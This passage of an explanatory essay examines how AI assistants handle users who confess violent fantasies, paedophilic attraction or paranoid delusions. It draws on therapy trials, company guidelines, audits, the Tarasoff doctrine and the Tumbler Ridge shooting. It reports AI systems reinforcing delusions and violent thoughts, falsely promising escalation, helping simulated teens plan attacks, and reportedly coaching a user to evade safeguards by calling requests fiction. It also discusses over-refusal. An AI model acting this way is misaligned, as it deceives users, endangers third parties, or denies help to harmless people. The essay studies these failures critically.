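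Beier and colleagues followed up 56 of the men, on average about six years after treatment. Of those who had abused a child before, 7.7% had done so again. None of the men without a history of such abuse had started. But 89.1% of those who had used child abuse images were still using them, although the images were less severe.

The second result is weak evidence, although it sounds the most encouraging for a man who has never offended. It covers 30 men, 21 of whom had already used abuse images, so only nine had never offended. Even if one man in ten went on to abuse a child, a group of 30 would occasionally contain none who did. The study also had no untreated group, so nobody knows how many of the men would have begun abusing children without therapy.

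König (2025), in *The German 'Dunkelfeld' Approach*, criticises the project more broadly. The results rely entirely on the men's own reports, and researchers can't check criminal records because the project promises anonymity. Nearly half of the eligible men weren't in the follow-up, and people who don't cooperate with treatment are more likely to reoffend. König also worries that the therapy could do harm, since a review of other programmes found more reoffending when low-risk offenders received treatment focused on risk.

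In *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse in the 'Dunkelfeld'* (2025), Beier, von Heyden and colleagues reply that criminal records would miss most of the offending. In their sample, the records would have shown almost none, while the men admitted to a great deal. They also dispute that these men are low-risk, because the forensic tools behind that label predict convictions, and most of the men's offences never led to one. They seem to be right about the records, which explains why they have to rely on the men's own accounts. But showing that the therapy works would take a comparison with similar men who didn't get it.

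A randomised trial of the therapy is part of a larger outside evaluation. According to a report by the German parliament's health committee (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Gesundheit*, 2025), that evaluation was due to run until June 2026, and parliament has extended the network's funding to the end of 2027. The trial will also use self-reported offending as an outcome, so it can address the lack of controls but not doubts about whether participants report honestly.

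Lätth, Landgren and colleagues (2022) tested online help in a randomised trial, *Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy*. Without learning anyone's identity, they recruited 160 people who had viewed child abuse material in the past week. Most were recruited through forums on the darknet, an encrypted part of the internet. Half received Prevent It, an eight-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy with written feedback from a therapist. The other half received a similar-looking placebo course that asked them to reflect on their behaviour but didn't teach them to change it.

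Viewing time fell more in the Prevent It group, but the difference was small (d = 0.18). Karolinska Institutet's *Reduced use of child sexual abuse material after online CBT* (2022) reports that viewing fell substantially in both groups, and that about half of those who still sent in data reported no viewing in the previous week. Only 37 people in the Prevent It group provided data after treatment, compared with 50 in the placebo group. Perhaps regular contact with a therapist who doesn't recoil caused much of the decline in both groups, or perhaps people volunteered when they were ready to stop anyway.

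Everyone in that trial was already using abuse material, so we can learn little from it about someone who has done nothing. *Prevent It 2.0*, a page from the university hospital in Hamburg (UKE), describes a revised programme for any adult worried about sexual urges towards children, including those who haven't offended. *A randomized controlled add-on trial of fluoxetine and cognitive behavioral therapy* describes a Swedish trial comparing an online information course alone with the same course plus either an antidepressant or therapy.

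An assistant can therefore tell the man that help exists, and that the evidence for it is promising but limited. It can also mention the Stop It Now helplines in the United States, Britain and Ireland, whose self-help pages Seto, Roche and colleagues (2025) studied in *Self-Help Seeking for People Concerned About Their Thoughts and Behaviors Regarding Children*. It should check a service's confidentiality policy before calling it confidential, because reporting laws differ between countries. A link alone may not be enough. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* describes an outpatient service that offered an assessment to 122 people, 59 of whom dropped out before finishing treatment. The assistant could offer to help him write the first email.

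The assistant must never produce sexual content about children, whatever reason he gives. He might ask for a story, a roleplay with invented characters, or something to "get it out of his system" so that no real child comes to harm. The therapy in Prevent It teaches people to notice and manage situations that tempt them, and supplying new sexual material would work against that. The assistant can say, "I won't write that in any form, but I'll still help you reach someone tonight." Asking for this material also has consequences that disclosing the attraction alone doesn't. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* says that the company bans accounts that upload child abuse material or ask for it, and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports.

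### Hostile beliefs that may be delusions

Suppose a man writes that his downstairs neighbour is pumping gas through the floor to poison him, and that he hates her for it. He may be right that something is wrong, since boilers leak and neighbours sometimes harass each other. But he also says that she signals to accomplices with her curtains and that the gas company is helping her. He may have a delusion, a false belief held with great certainty regardless of the evidence against it.

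Agreeing with him is the most obvious mistake. Even sympathy can amount to agreement if the assistant says how terrible it must be to have a neighbour like that. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a language model play users with various psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with chatbots. They found that replies that would support most people could reinforce the process that made a user vulnerable. With a user prone to psychosis, validation could strengthen an unusual belief, and the problem worsened as the conversation went on.

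Arguing doesn't work well either. The assistant knows nothing about this neighbour, and if it insists that she is innocent, he may decide that the assistant is part of the plot, which would leave him with one fewer place to talk. GPT-4 talked many people out of conspiracy theories in a study, but it had public facts to use, and the volunteers weren't in the middle of a psychotic episode.

Therapists who treat psychosis usually take a third approach. They accept that the fear is real, say honestly that they don't share the belief, and ask how it is affecting the person. An assistant could say: "It must be exhausting to feel unsafe in your own home. I don't see it the way you do, and I can't tell from here what's causing the smell. If you think there's gas, get out and call the gas emergency line. How long has it been since you slept properly?" The advice about the gas is sensible whether or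 not he is ill. The question about sleep matters because lack of sleep can make psychosis worse, and he may agree to see a doctor about his sleep even if he wouldn't see one about his neighbour.

This is more urgent when the person is hostile, because someone who believes a neighbour is killing him may see attacking her as self-defence. The assistant should ask whether he has thought of doing anything to stop her. If he has, it should respond as it would when the former employee mentions an address and a date, and urge him to get emergency help or have a relative come over.

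Getting the early replies right also helps. When a chatbot's reply first became seriously concerning, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced it with a calmer version and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies were less concerning for at least the next five turns, though only by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows how chatbots react to their own earlier words but can't show whether a real person would have calmed down.

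The robbery victim's case is different. Her belief is false and hostile, but she reached it by overgeneralising from a real event, as many people do, and she is asking whether she is wrong. An assistant that treated every bigoted belief as a possible delusion would insult people who are merely mistaken and withhold an argument that might have changed their minds.

### Users under 18

A 15-year-old who writes that he imagines killing the boys who bully him needs much the same first reply as an adult. Such fantasies are common at his age, and the Zurich research suggests they are often linked to mistreatment. The assistant should ask whether the bullying is still happening and whether he has thought of acting on the fantasies. But he can't change schools or hire a lawyer by himself, so he needs an adult's help much sooner than the former employee does.

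It is safer to ask him first, "Is there an adult you'd trust with this?" than to give the usual advice to talk to a parent, which is bad advice if he imagines killing a father who beats him. If he can't think of anyone, the assistant can suggest a school counsellor or a children's helpline. If he mentions a weapon or a day, the assistant should be even quicker to urge him to get help, because most of the young mass shooters in the study by Peterson and colleagues had told somebody beforehand.

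Companies also set stricter rules for teenagers. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these principles conflict. According to Fox News, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, rules out violent or sexual roleplay with users aged 13 to 17, even when it isn't graphic. An assistant following this rule would refuse to act out the boy's revenge with him. That seems right, since his targets are real and he sees them every day, but it would be unfortunate if the same caution stopped him from describing the fantasy at all.

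Teenagers who worry about being attracted to younger children need particular care. A 14-year-old with a crush on a 12-year-old is in a very different position from an adult attracted to children. Psychiatrists don't diagnose paedophilic disorder in anyone under 16, so the assistant shouldn't suggest that label. It should also find out whether someone has abused the teenager or sent them images that started the worry.

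Help for this group used to be scarce, but that is changing. *Adolescents in the Dunkelfeld* reports on minors who took an anonymous self-test on Troubled Desire, a self-help website for people attracted to children. At the time, the site was offering a therapeutic chat as part of a study that didn't include minors. *A Feasibility Study of a Canadian Child Sexual Abuse Perpetration Prevention Program* names two programmes designed for adolescents, Help Wanted and What's OK, and says that the Dunkelfeld project now accepts people aged 12 to 18.

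An assistant often doesn't know a user's age. Software can estimate it from what someone writes, but will sometimes classify an adult as a child or a child as an adult. Asking "Who do you live with?" may be more useful than asking for an age, because a teenager who would lie about their birthday may still mention living with their mother.

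## How do today's assistants respond?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. Both companies oppose flattery and needless lecturing, so an assistant that followed either description should treat the three invented users fairly well. Tests suggest that real assistants are less consistent. Most of those tests, though, involve people who are in a mental health crisis or planning violence, and few involve users who confide an ugly thought but don't intend to act on it.

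### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the spec, the model should work out what people want instead of following their words literally, and it shouldn't tell them what it thinks they want to hear. It can take a side when someone asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

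The robbery victim did ask, so under these rules she should get a direct answer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected, who could include her neighbours as well as her.

The values don't determine how an assistant should reply to the former employee. He seems to want an audience for his daydream, so faithfulness to his intent is a reason to listen, but care for him may be a reason to ask whether the habit is good for him. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and his may be one of them.

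The nearest published example is about an angry email. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying the model can point out that a user might regret sending the email and help them reflect. But the model mustn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. By analogy, the model could ask the former employee how he feels after imagining his manager's death, but shouldn't decide for him that he has to stop.

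An angry email is an easy case, though. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI treated kindness and loving humanity as matters of style and cut or played down its guidance on them. That guidance could matter more to someone who has just confessed a shameful thought than to a programmer, because they may notice the tone of the reply before anything else.

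The old Spec, from October 2025, dealt with confessions more directly (OpenAI, 2025). The model was supposed to avoid judging or moralising when someone confessed to wrongdoing, and to give clear warnings if anyone was in immediate danger. OpenAI ruled out helping with violence or child abuse, whatever a user asked for, but made as many rules as possible easy for users to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

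Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can change many of the defaults. A companion app could make a model more agreeable than it is in ChatGPT, and testing ChatGPT wouldn't reveal this.

OpenAI admitted in October 2025 that its models didn't yet fully reflect the Spec, and said the same about the new version a year later. Since March 2026 it has had tests that measure how well its models follow the Spec, which Guo and Wolfe describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026).

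### Anthropic's constitution and other companies' rules

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution relies less on rules than the Model Spec does, and more on describing the character that Claude should have. It lists several signs of excessive caution, including moralising when nobody asked, assuming bad intentions on thin evidence and refusing to engage with fiction. Claude also shouldn't flatter people or try to make them dependent on it. If someone relies on it for emotional support, it can give that support while helping them find other sources.

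An exercise from the constitution is especially useful here: Claude should imagine the same message coming from a thousand people and choose the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. Nearly all of the people who write what the former employee wrote will never hurt anyone, so treating them as suspects would insult almost everybody. Asking whether the thought has ever felt like more than imagining would barely bother the harmless ones, and it might reveal the rare person who would hurt someone.

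Stated intentions can change the answer. In one of the constitution's examples, Claude should explain how to reset the password for an online bank account, but not to someone who says he wants to steal his grandmother's money. The former employee hasn't requested anything or said they plan to commit a crime, so Claude has to use its own judgement.

The constitution's instructions can also be in tension. Claude should normally keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself, but it should also avoid false balance and be willing to state uncomfortable truths. If the robbery victim went on to ask about immigration policy, Claude would have to withhold its opinion on the policy but still tell her that one robber is no evidence about millions of people.

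Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app mostly concern what Gemini shouldn't produce, such as instructions for self-harm or calls for violence against a group. They are less helpful when a user is only confessing a thought.

In August 2025, the journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed a leaked part of Meta's internal rulebook, which allowed the company's chatbots to write statements demeaning people because of their race. Under that rule, a chatbot could have given the robbery victim a paragraph of arguments for her prejudice if she had asked for one. Meta said it was revising the rulebook.

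### Remembering danger from one chat to the next

An assistant that considers each chat separately can miss a danger that builds slowly. The former employee might describe his daydream on Monday, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask when the last bus leaves for Mill Lane. The question looks innocent to an assistant that can't see Monday's chat.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a partial solution. In rare, high-risk situations, a separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about what the user said. ChatGPT can draw on these in later chats, and may then refuse to give certain details, try to calm the person down or suggest something safer. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

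In OpenAI's own tests, the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% when signs of harm to others were spread across several conversations. In long single conversations about harming others, the improvement was only 16%, compared with 50% for suicide and self-harm.

The announcement doesn't give the rates before and after, so these figures are hard to interpret. A 52% improvement would bring the rate of safe responses to 76% if it had started at 50%, but to only 38% if it had started at 25%.

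OpenAI also checked whether the notes made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference. But the former employee's chats aren't everyday ones, though they probably aren't dangerous. A note that he fantasises about killing his old manager could be accurate and still make ChatGPT more cautious when he asks for help with a job application, which may be what he most needs. The notes can also be wrong, as they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether users can read or correct them.

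### The plan to end chats about violence

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced stricter measures, including a plan to let ChatGPT end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also stop reconstructing past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so the limit will apply to novelists and historians as well as to people who admire the attacker. ChatGPT will also restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers, even when nothing suggests that they intend violence.

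The company said these safeguards would start rolling out within a few weeks. In early December, it was still unclear whether ChatGPT had closed any chats under the new policy. Some users complained in November that OpenAI had suddenly deactivated their accounts, but there is no sign that this was part of the same change. *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mentions other explanations, such as a suspected link to an account OpenAI had already closed. One user lost access to notes and diaries stored in ChatGPT. A temporary pause would be less serious, but it could still cut someone off from their diary at a bad moment.

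OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical, political and personal talk of violence from talk that may be dangerous. The former employee's daydreams are both fictional and personal, but software could easily count them as fixation if he returns to them every Sunday. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs and is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

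In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end chats as a last resort against persistently abusive users, partly to protect Claude's welfare in case it has any. The company instructed Claude not to use this ability when someone might be about to harm themselves or another person. Under OpenAI's policy, by contrast, a fixation on seriously harming someone would end the chat.

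### Should an assistant end the chat if there is no plan?

The best argument for ending the chat is that the assistant may have become part of the habit. If the former employee has spent three hours perfecting a single death scene, closing the chat at least stops the rehearsal and gives him time to calm down. Ending the chat also limits how badly the assistant can behave, since the chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit tended to get worse as a conversation went on. A closed chat is also harder to get around than a refusal, because the user can't just rephrase the request.

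But closing the chat also ends the assistant's chance to find out whether he is dangerous. If he starts another chat, he may leave out whatever he thinks got the first one closed. He might also move to a downloaded model that nobody monitors, or to a forum where people encourage him.

People with OCD could be among the first to have their chats ended. To software, a mother with OCD who asks every night whether she will throw her baby down the stairs looks a lot like someone fixated on harming a child. Ending the conversation would cut off the reassurance, which could even be useful if the assistant explained why and helped her contact a therapist. Without an explanation, she would probably conclude that the assistant had classified her as dangerous.

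If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI alerts the parent when it deactivates the teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for when it pauses the account. Most parents should probably know, but a boy who keeps writing about killing the father who beats him may be in more danger once his father receives the alert.

When there is no plan, it would usually be better for the assistant to refuse to add to the scene but keep talking. If the user keeps demanding new scenes, closing the chat becomes reasonable, but the assistant should use its last message to explain the decision, tell him how to reach a person and make clear that he can come back. OpenAI seems to have something similar in mind for another kind of harm. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announces measures that interrupt harmful behaviour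 and also direct people to help.

### What the tests have found

Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit is the most systematic test of chatbots in mental health conversations. It used 30 simulated users, each with a psychiatric vulnerability and a particular aim for the conversation. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, and a model then scored each chatbot reply on 13 kinds of risk.

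Varying the aim matters because two people with the same vulnerability can want different things. Someone prone to paranoia might want comfort, or might want the chatbot to agree that the neighbour is guilty. Most of the chatbots showed significant risks with almost every kind of user, though newer models did better. The audit also found trade-offs, where a chatbot that did well on one kind of risk did worse on another. So a company that trains its assistant never to encourage violence could end up with one that rejects people for mentioning it.

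Simulated users may not behave like real ones, so records of actual conversations are a useful check. In March 2026, Jared Moore and colleagues published a study of 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Users rarely expressed violent thoughts, but when they did, the chatbots often failed to discourage those thoughts and in a substantial minority of cases encouraged them.

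That is alarming, but it doesn't show how often assistants behave this way. Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and someone whose assistant had calmed them down would have had no reason to join. Many of the conversations were also with older models, such as GPT-4o.

Over nearly a month of conversation in 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, read more than a million words of the exchange with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's own safety tools would have flagged ChatGPT's messages repeatedly. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report the problem to OpenAI, it falsely promised to escalate the conversation for review. Brooks wasn't violent, but such a promise could be dangerous if someone confessed a plan and believed help was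 coming.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, worked with CNN to test how chatbots respond to young people who seem to be planning an attack. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and showed signs of violent intent before asking about targets and weapons. Eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped. Claude refused in 68% of its replies and Snapchat's My AI in 54%, while Meta AI and Perplexity helped almost every time. The results came out in March 2026, but the researchers ran the tests in November and December 2025, so the models tested are now about a year old.

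This test is relevant to telling plans from thoughts because many of the questions would have been harmless from a stranger, so a chatbot could pass only by connecting them with what the boy had said earlier. We can learn little from the results about how the same chatbots would treat a boy who only wanted to describe how much he hated his bullies.

OpenAI's own figures are more encouraging. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that the share of replies that fell short of the company's standards dropped by 65% to 80% after it worked with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI chose both the standards and the test cases.

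There are few independent results for late 2026. The most relevant one is for ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI launched in August. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* promised stronger built-in protections. In October, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested this version extensively and found that it failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026).

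### When assistants refuse harmless people

Researchers use the term over-refusal for when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Meta's Llama 2, released that year, fully refused 38% of them. OR-Bench, a much larger test from 2024, found that models better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

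Those models are long out of date, and such crude refusals have become much rarer. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests in its tests on suicide and self-harm. The model also responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but only 86% of the time in longer, harder conversations. This suggests that testing only single messages can make a model look safer than it is.

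We can't learn much about lecturing from these figures. An assistant can answer the robbery victim's question, add two paragraphs about the history of racism, and still get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals. It could also send the mother a list of crisis hotline numbers, which may feel like a refusal even though it isn't one.

Lack of knowledge is probably not the main problem. In 2024, Jiyeong Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 sixteen written descriptions of people with OCD, and it named the disorder every time. Doctors and therapists who had read similar descriptions in earlier studies did worse. So an assistant that reacts to the mother with alarm may well be able to recognise an intrusive thought but be following a cautious habit from its training. The descriptions were tidy, though, and the mother may leave out the details that would make her case easy to recognise.

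How an assistant refuses also matters. In 2024, Joel Wester and colleagues compared several styles of refusal and found that brief refusals without a reason frustrated people most. People generally liked being steered towards something the assistant could do. The participants weren't confessing anything, but there is little reason to think someone who feels ashamed would prefer a curt refusal.

### What the tests leave out

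A chatbot that refused every request would have scored perfectly in the test with the fake 13-year-olds, because all of them were planning violence, and one that answered every request would score perfectly on XSTest's safe questions. A company can therefore improve either score without making its chatbot better at telling dangerous people from harmless ones.

A more useful test would give the assistant an ambiguous message, such as "I keep thinking about killing him", and vary who had written it, from a frightened new father to someone who has just bought a gun. The researchers would then check whether the assistant asked a question that could tell these writers apart, and whether it changed its manner once it had the answer.

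Even that would measure only the replies. The audits and refusal tests don't track how people with no intention of hurting anyone are doing a month later. Raters could give the same reply a high score whether the mother went on to tell her doctor or to ask an assistant for reassurance six times a night. The score could also be high whether the former employee lost interest in his daydream or learned to keep it to himself.

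Researchers would struggle to run such a study as an experiment, since they could hardly shut out distressed people at random. But if OpenAI's software gives each chat a score for fixation on violence, the company could instead compare people whose chats scored just high enough to be closed with people whose chats scored just below that. The two groups should be very similar, so the closure would probably explain any later difference in whether they came back, sought help or talked more about violence.

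OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data from the second half of 2026. It hasn't said whether the data will include what happened to people after ChatGPT closed their chats.

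## When should a confidant warn others?

Once the former employee has mentioned his manager's address and the day the manager will be home alone, a well-judged reply may not be enough. The manager doesn't know he may be in danger, and the assistant can't go to his house, so someone else would have to warn him or call the police. Therapists have faced the choice of whether to warn others for decades, and in much of the United States the law specifies what they should do.

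### The Tarasoff case

Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, was obsessed with Tatiana Tarasoff, who didn't return his feelings. In August 1969 he told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have found out who she was.

Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar so that a hospital could assess him. The officers thought he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to commit Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar stopped going to therapy, and in October he shot and stabbed Tarasoff to death.

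Her parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. They had to overcome an old rule of American law that people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else. A man who overhears a murder plot in a bar, for example, usually breaks no law by keeping quiet. But the rule has an exception for anyone with a special relationship to the dangerous person or the victim.

In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that treating a patient creates such a relationship. If a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient seriously endangers another person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many people still call this duty to protect a "duty to warn", the term used in an earlier version of the judgment from 1974. But a therapist can sometimes meet the duty without warning anybody, for example by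 getting the patient into hospital.

Justice Mathew Tobriner, writing for the majority, accepted that therapists would sometimes give unnecessary warnings, but thought that saving lives justified this. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," he wrote. The court did not hold the police liable, because they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff.

Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that the duty would cause more violence than it prevented. People with violent impulses would avoid therapy or hide them, and treatment would fail because it depends on trust. Therapists, afraid of lawsuits, would also have harmless patients committed. Justice Stanley Mosk took a middle position, agreeing that the therapists could be liable if they had actually predicted the violence. But he rejected liability for violence that therapists should have predicted but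 didn't, because he didn't believe the profession had any reliable standard for predicting it.

The court decided only that the parents would have a case if their account was true. The two sides later settled, so no jury ruled on whether the therapists had been negligent.

### How far the duty extends

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 American states that require therapists to warn or protect, and 17 that only permit them to. Four recognise no such duty in any form. In Texas, one of the permissive states, a therapist may tell the police or medical staff about a dangerous patient, but the state's Supreme Court refused in 1999 to make this compulsory.

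California soon narrowed its own rule. In 1980 its Supreme Court considered the case of a boy in custody who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if he got out. The county released him, and within a day he killed one. The court found that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had not threatened a particular child. A 1985 statute then limited the therapist's duty to cases where the patient has voiced a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

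In Washington State, by contrast, a psychiatrist's duty can extend to anyone the patient foreseeably endangers, even if the patient has named nobody. The state's Supreme Court held this in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). Jan DeMeerleer had seen the same psychiatrist for about nine years and had sometimes talked about killing people, but he had never threatened his former fiancée in these sessions. In 2010 he killed her and her nine-year-old son, and then himself. The court left a jury to decide whether this attack was foreseeable.

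In Canada's leading case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man awaiting sentence told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kidnap and kill prostitutes in a particular part of Vancouver. The Supreme Court allowed the psychiatrist to reveal this. It set out three things to weigh: whether the risk to an identifiable person or group is clear, whether it is a risk of death or serious injury, and whether it is imminent. The court didn't decide whether the psychiatrist had a duty to speak.

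These differences would matter to a therapist treating the former employee. As long as he describes only daydreams, a therapist in California would know of an identifiable victim but not of any threat. A therapist in Washington would have to worry that a jury might later call the danger foreseeable, because danger usually looks foreseeable after a murder.

### Does a duty to warn save lives?

The economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States adopted their rules in different years and forms, so he could compare changes in homicide rates in states that had just imposed a duty with changes elsewhere. He controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends. Laws that required therapists to warn appeared to raise homicides by about 5%.

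If that is right, the duty has caused far more deaths than it has prevented. But states didn't adopt these laws at random, and American murder rates rose and fell steeply in the 1980s and 1990s for other reasons, such as the crack trade, which hit some states much harder than others. Edwards also had no data on whether anyone had avoided therapy or hidden a violent thought. The effect looks suspiciously large, too. Jeffrey Swanson, who studies violence and mental illness, estimates that serious mental illness accounts for only about 4% of violence in the United States. To raise homicides by 5%, the laws would have to more than double that contribution or change the behaviour of many people who aren't seriously ill.

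There is more direct evidence that people say less when they know a listener may report them. Ford and colleagues (1997) had 562 Californian teenagers listen to a recording of a doctor's visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions for danger, or didn't mention it. Of the teenagers who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive matters, compared with 39% of those who heard neither. Of those promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would be willing to come back, compared with 62% of those who heard the promise with exceptions. The teenagers were answering about an imaginary visit, so the effect on real patients could be larger or smaller.

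The most worrying result comes from a sexual disorders clinic at Johns Hopkins University in Maryland. Berlin, Malin and Dean (1991) described what happened there after the state began requiring psychiatrists to report patients who admitted sexually abusing children. Patients in treatment had disclosed about 21 relapses a year before the change, and disclosed none afterwards. Abusers unknown to the authorities also stopped referring themselves for help, and the law didn't help identify any more abused children through the clinic. This was only one clinic, but a fall to zero is hard to attribute to chance. Maryland's rule was also much stricter than Tarasoff, since it covered past acts and left no room for judgement. A broad reporting rule at an AI company could similarly deter the disclosures it depends on.

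Nobody has a good count of the murders that warnings have prevented, because the statistics don't record someone who was warned, stayed with her sister for a month, and survived.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

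Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account. Employees read the conversations, and the company banned her. The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI considered alerting the police but didn't. Lior explains that the company required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others before making a report, and that OpenAI said the conversations didn't meet that threshold. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT, and OpenAI went to the police after the shooting.

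In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't told the police about the banned account. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that the company's account of its safety measures, published a few days later, didn't mention Tumbler Ridge.

The ban protected nobody. Losing an account is a reasonable penalty for a spammer, but a person who may be planning a shooting can open another in a few minutes, and by then the company has lost track of the account it knew about. OpenAI now says it tries to find and close a banned user's other accounts. That may stop ChatGPT from helping the user, but the people around them still don't know about the danger.

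The parents of a girl whom Van Rootselaar critically wounded sued OpenAI in March, and more families sued in April. In September, another 30 people who were at the school filed claims against the company and Altman, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new claims on OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Later that month, the province filed its own lawsuit in California, as Mall (2026) reported in *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*. That case may not be easy to win, as Lee describes the province's legal theory as new and the obstacles as real in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*.

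### What is still in dispute

OpenAI admits that it banned the account but didn't call the police, and that the shooter got around the ban. Most of the rest is alleged. One of the April lawsuits claims that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). If so, reviewers had evidence of more than a violent fantasy. The September claims accuse executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety, as Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

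The magazine Mother Jones, relying on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get past its safeguards by calling her scenarios fictional. It also reportedly called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and suggested improvements. If these reports are accurate, ChatGPT's own failure came before the failure to call the police. It should have refused to help and asked her what was going on, long before a reviewer saw anything.

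The public may soon be able to judge for itself. On December 3, California federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the chat logs released on December 8, except those with advice about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had tried to keep them sealed. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

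OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Californian lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the shooting involves the province's police, schools, mental health treatment and gun laws. The argument is about where to hold the trial, but it also raises the harder question of whether a call from OpenAI would have changed anything. The police might have visited Van Rootselaar in June 2025, taken away any guns and got her help. They might also have found her rational and left, as the campus police did with Poddar. The families will have to persuade a court that the first outcome was likely enough.

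The logs will also be easy to misjudge, because anyone who reads them will know what happened later, which the reviewers didn't. A fair test would compare her conversations with those of every other user OpenAI banned for violence that month. If hers stood out, the company made a bad mistake. But if a thousand users had written much the same and gone on to hurt nobody, a rule that reported her to the police would also have sent the police to them.

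It isn't clear that a therapist who had heard the same things would have had a duty to report her. If she named no target, a therapist in California could probably have kept quiet without breaking the law, though one in Washington might not have been able to.

### The standards companies use now

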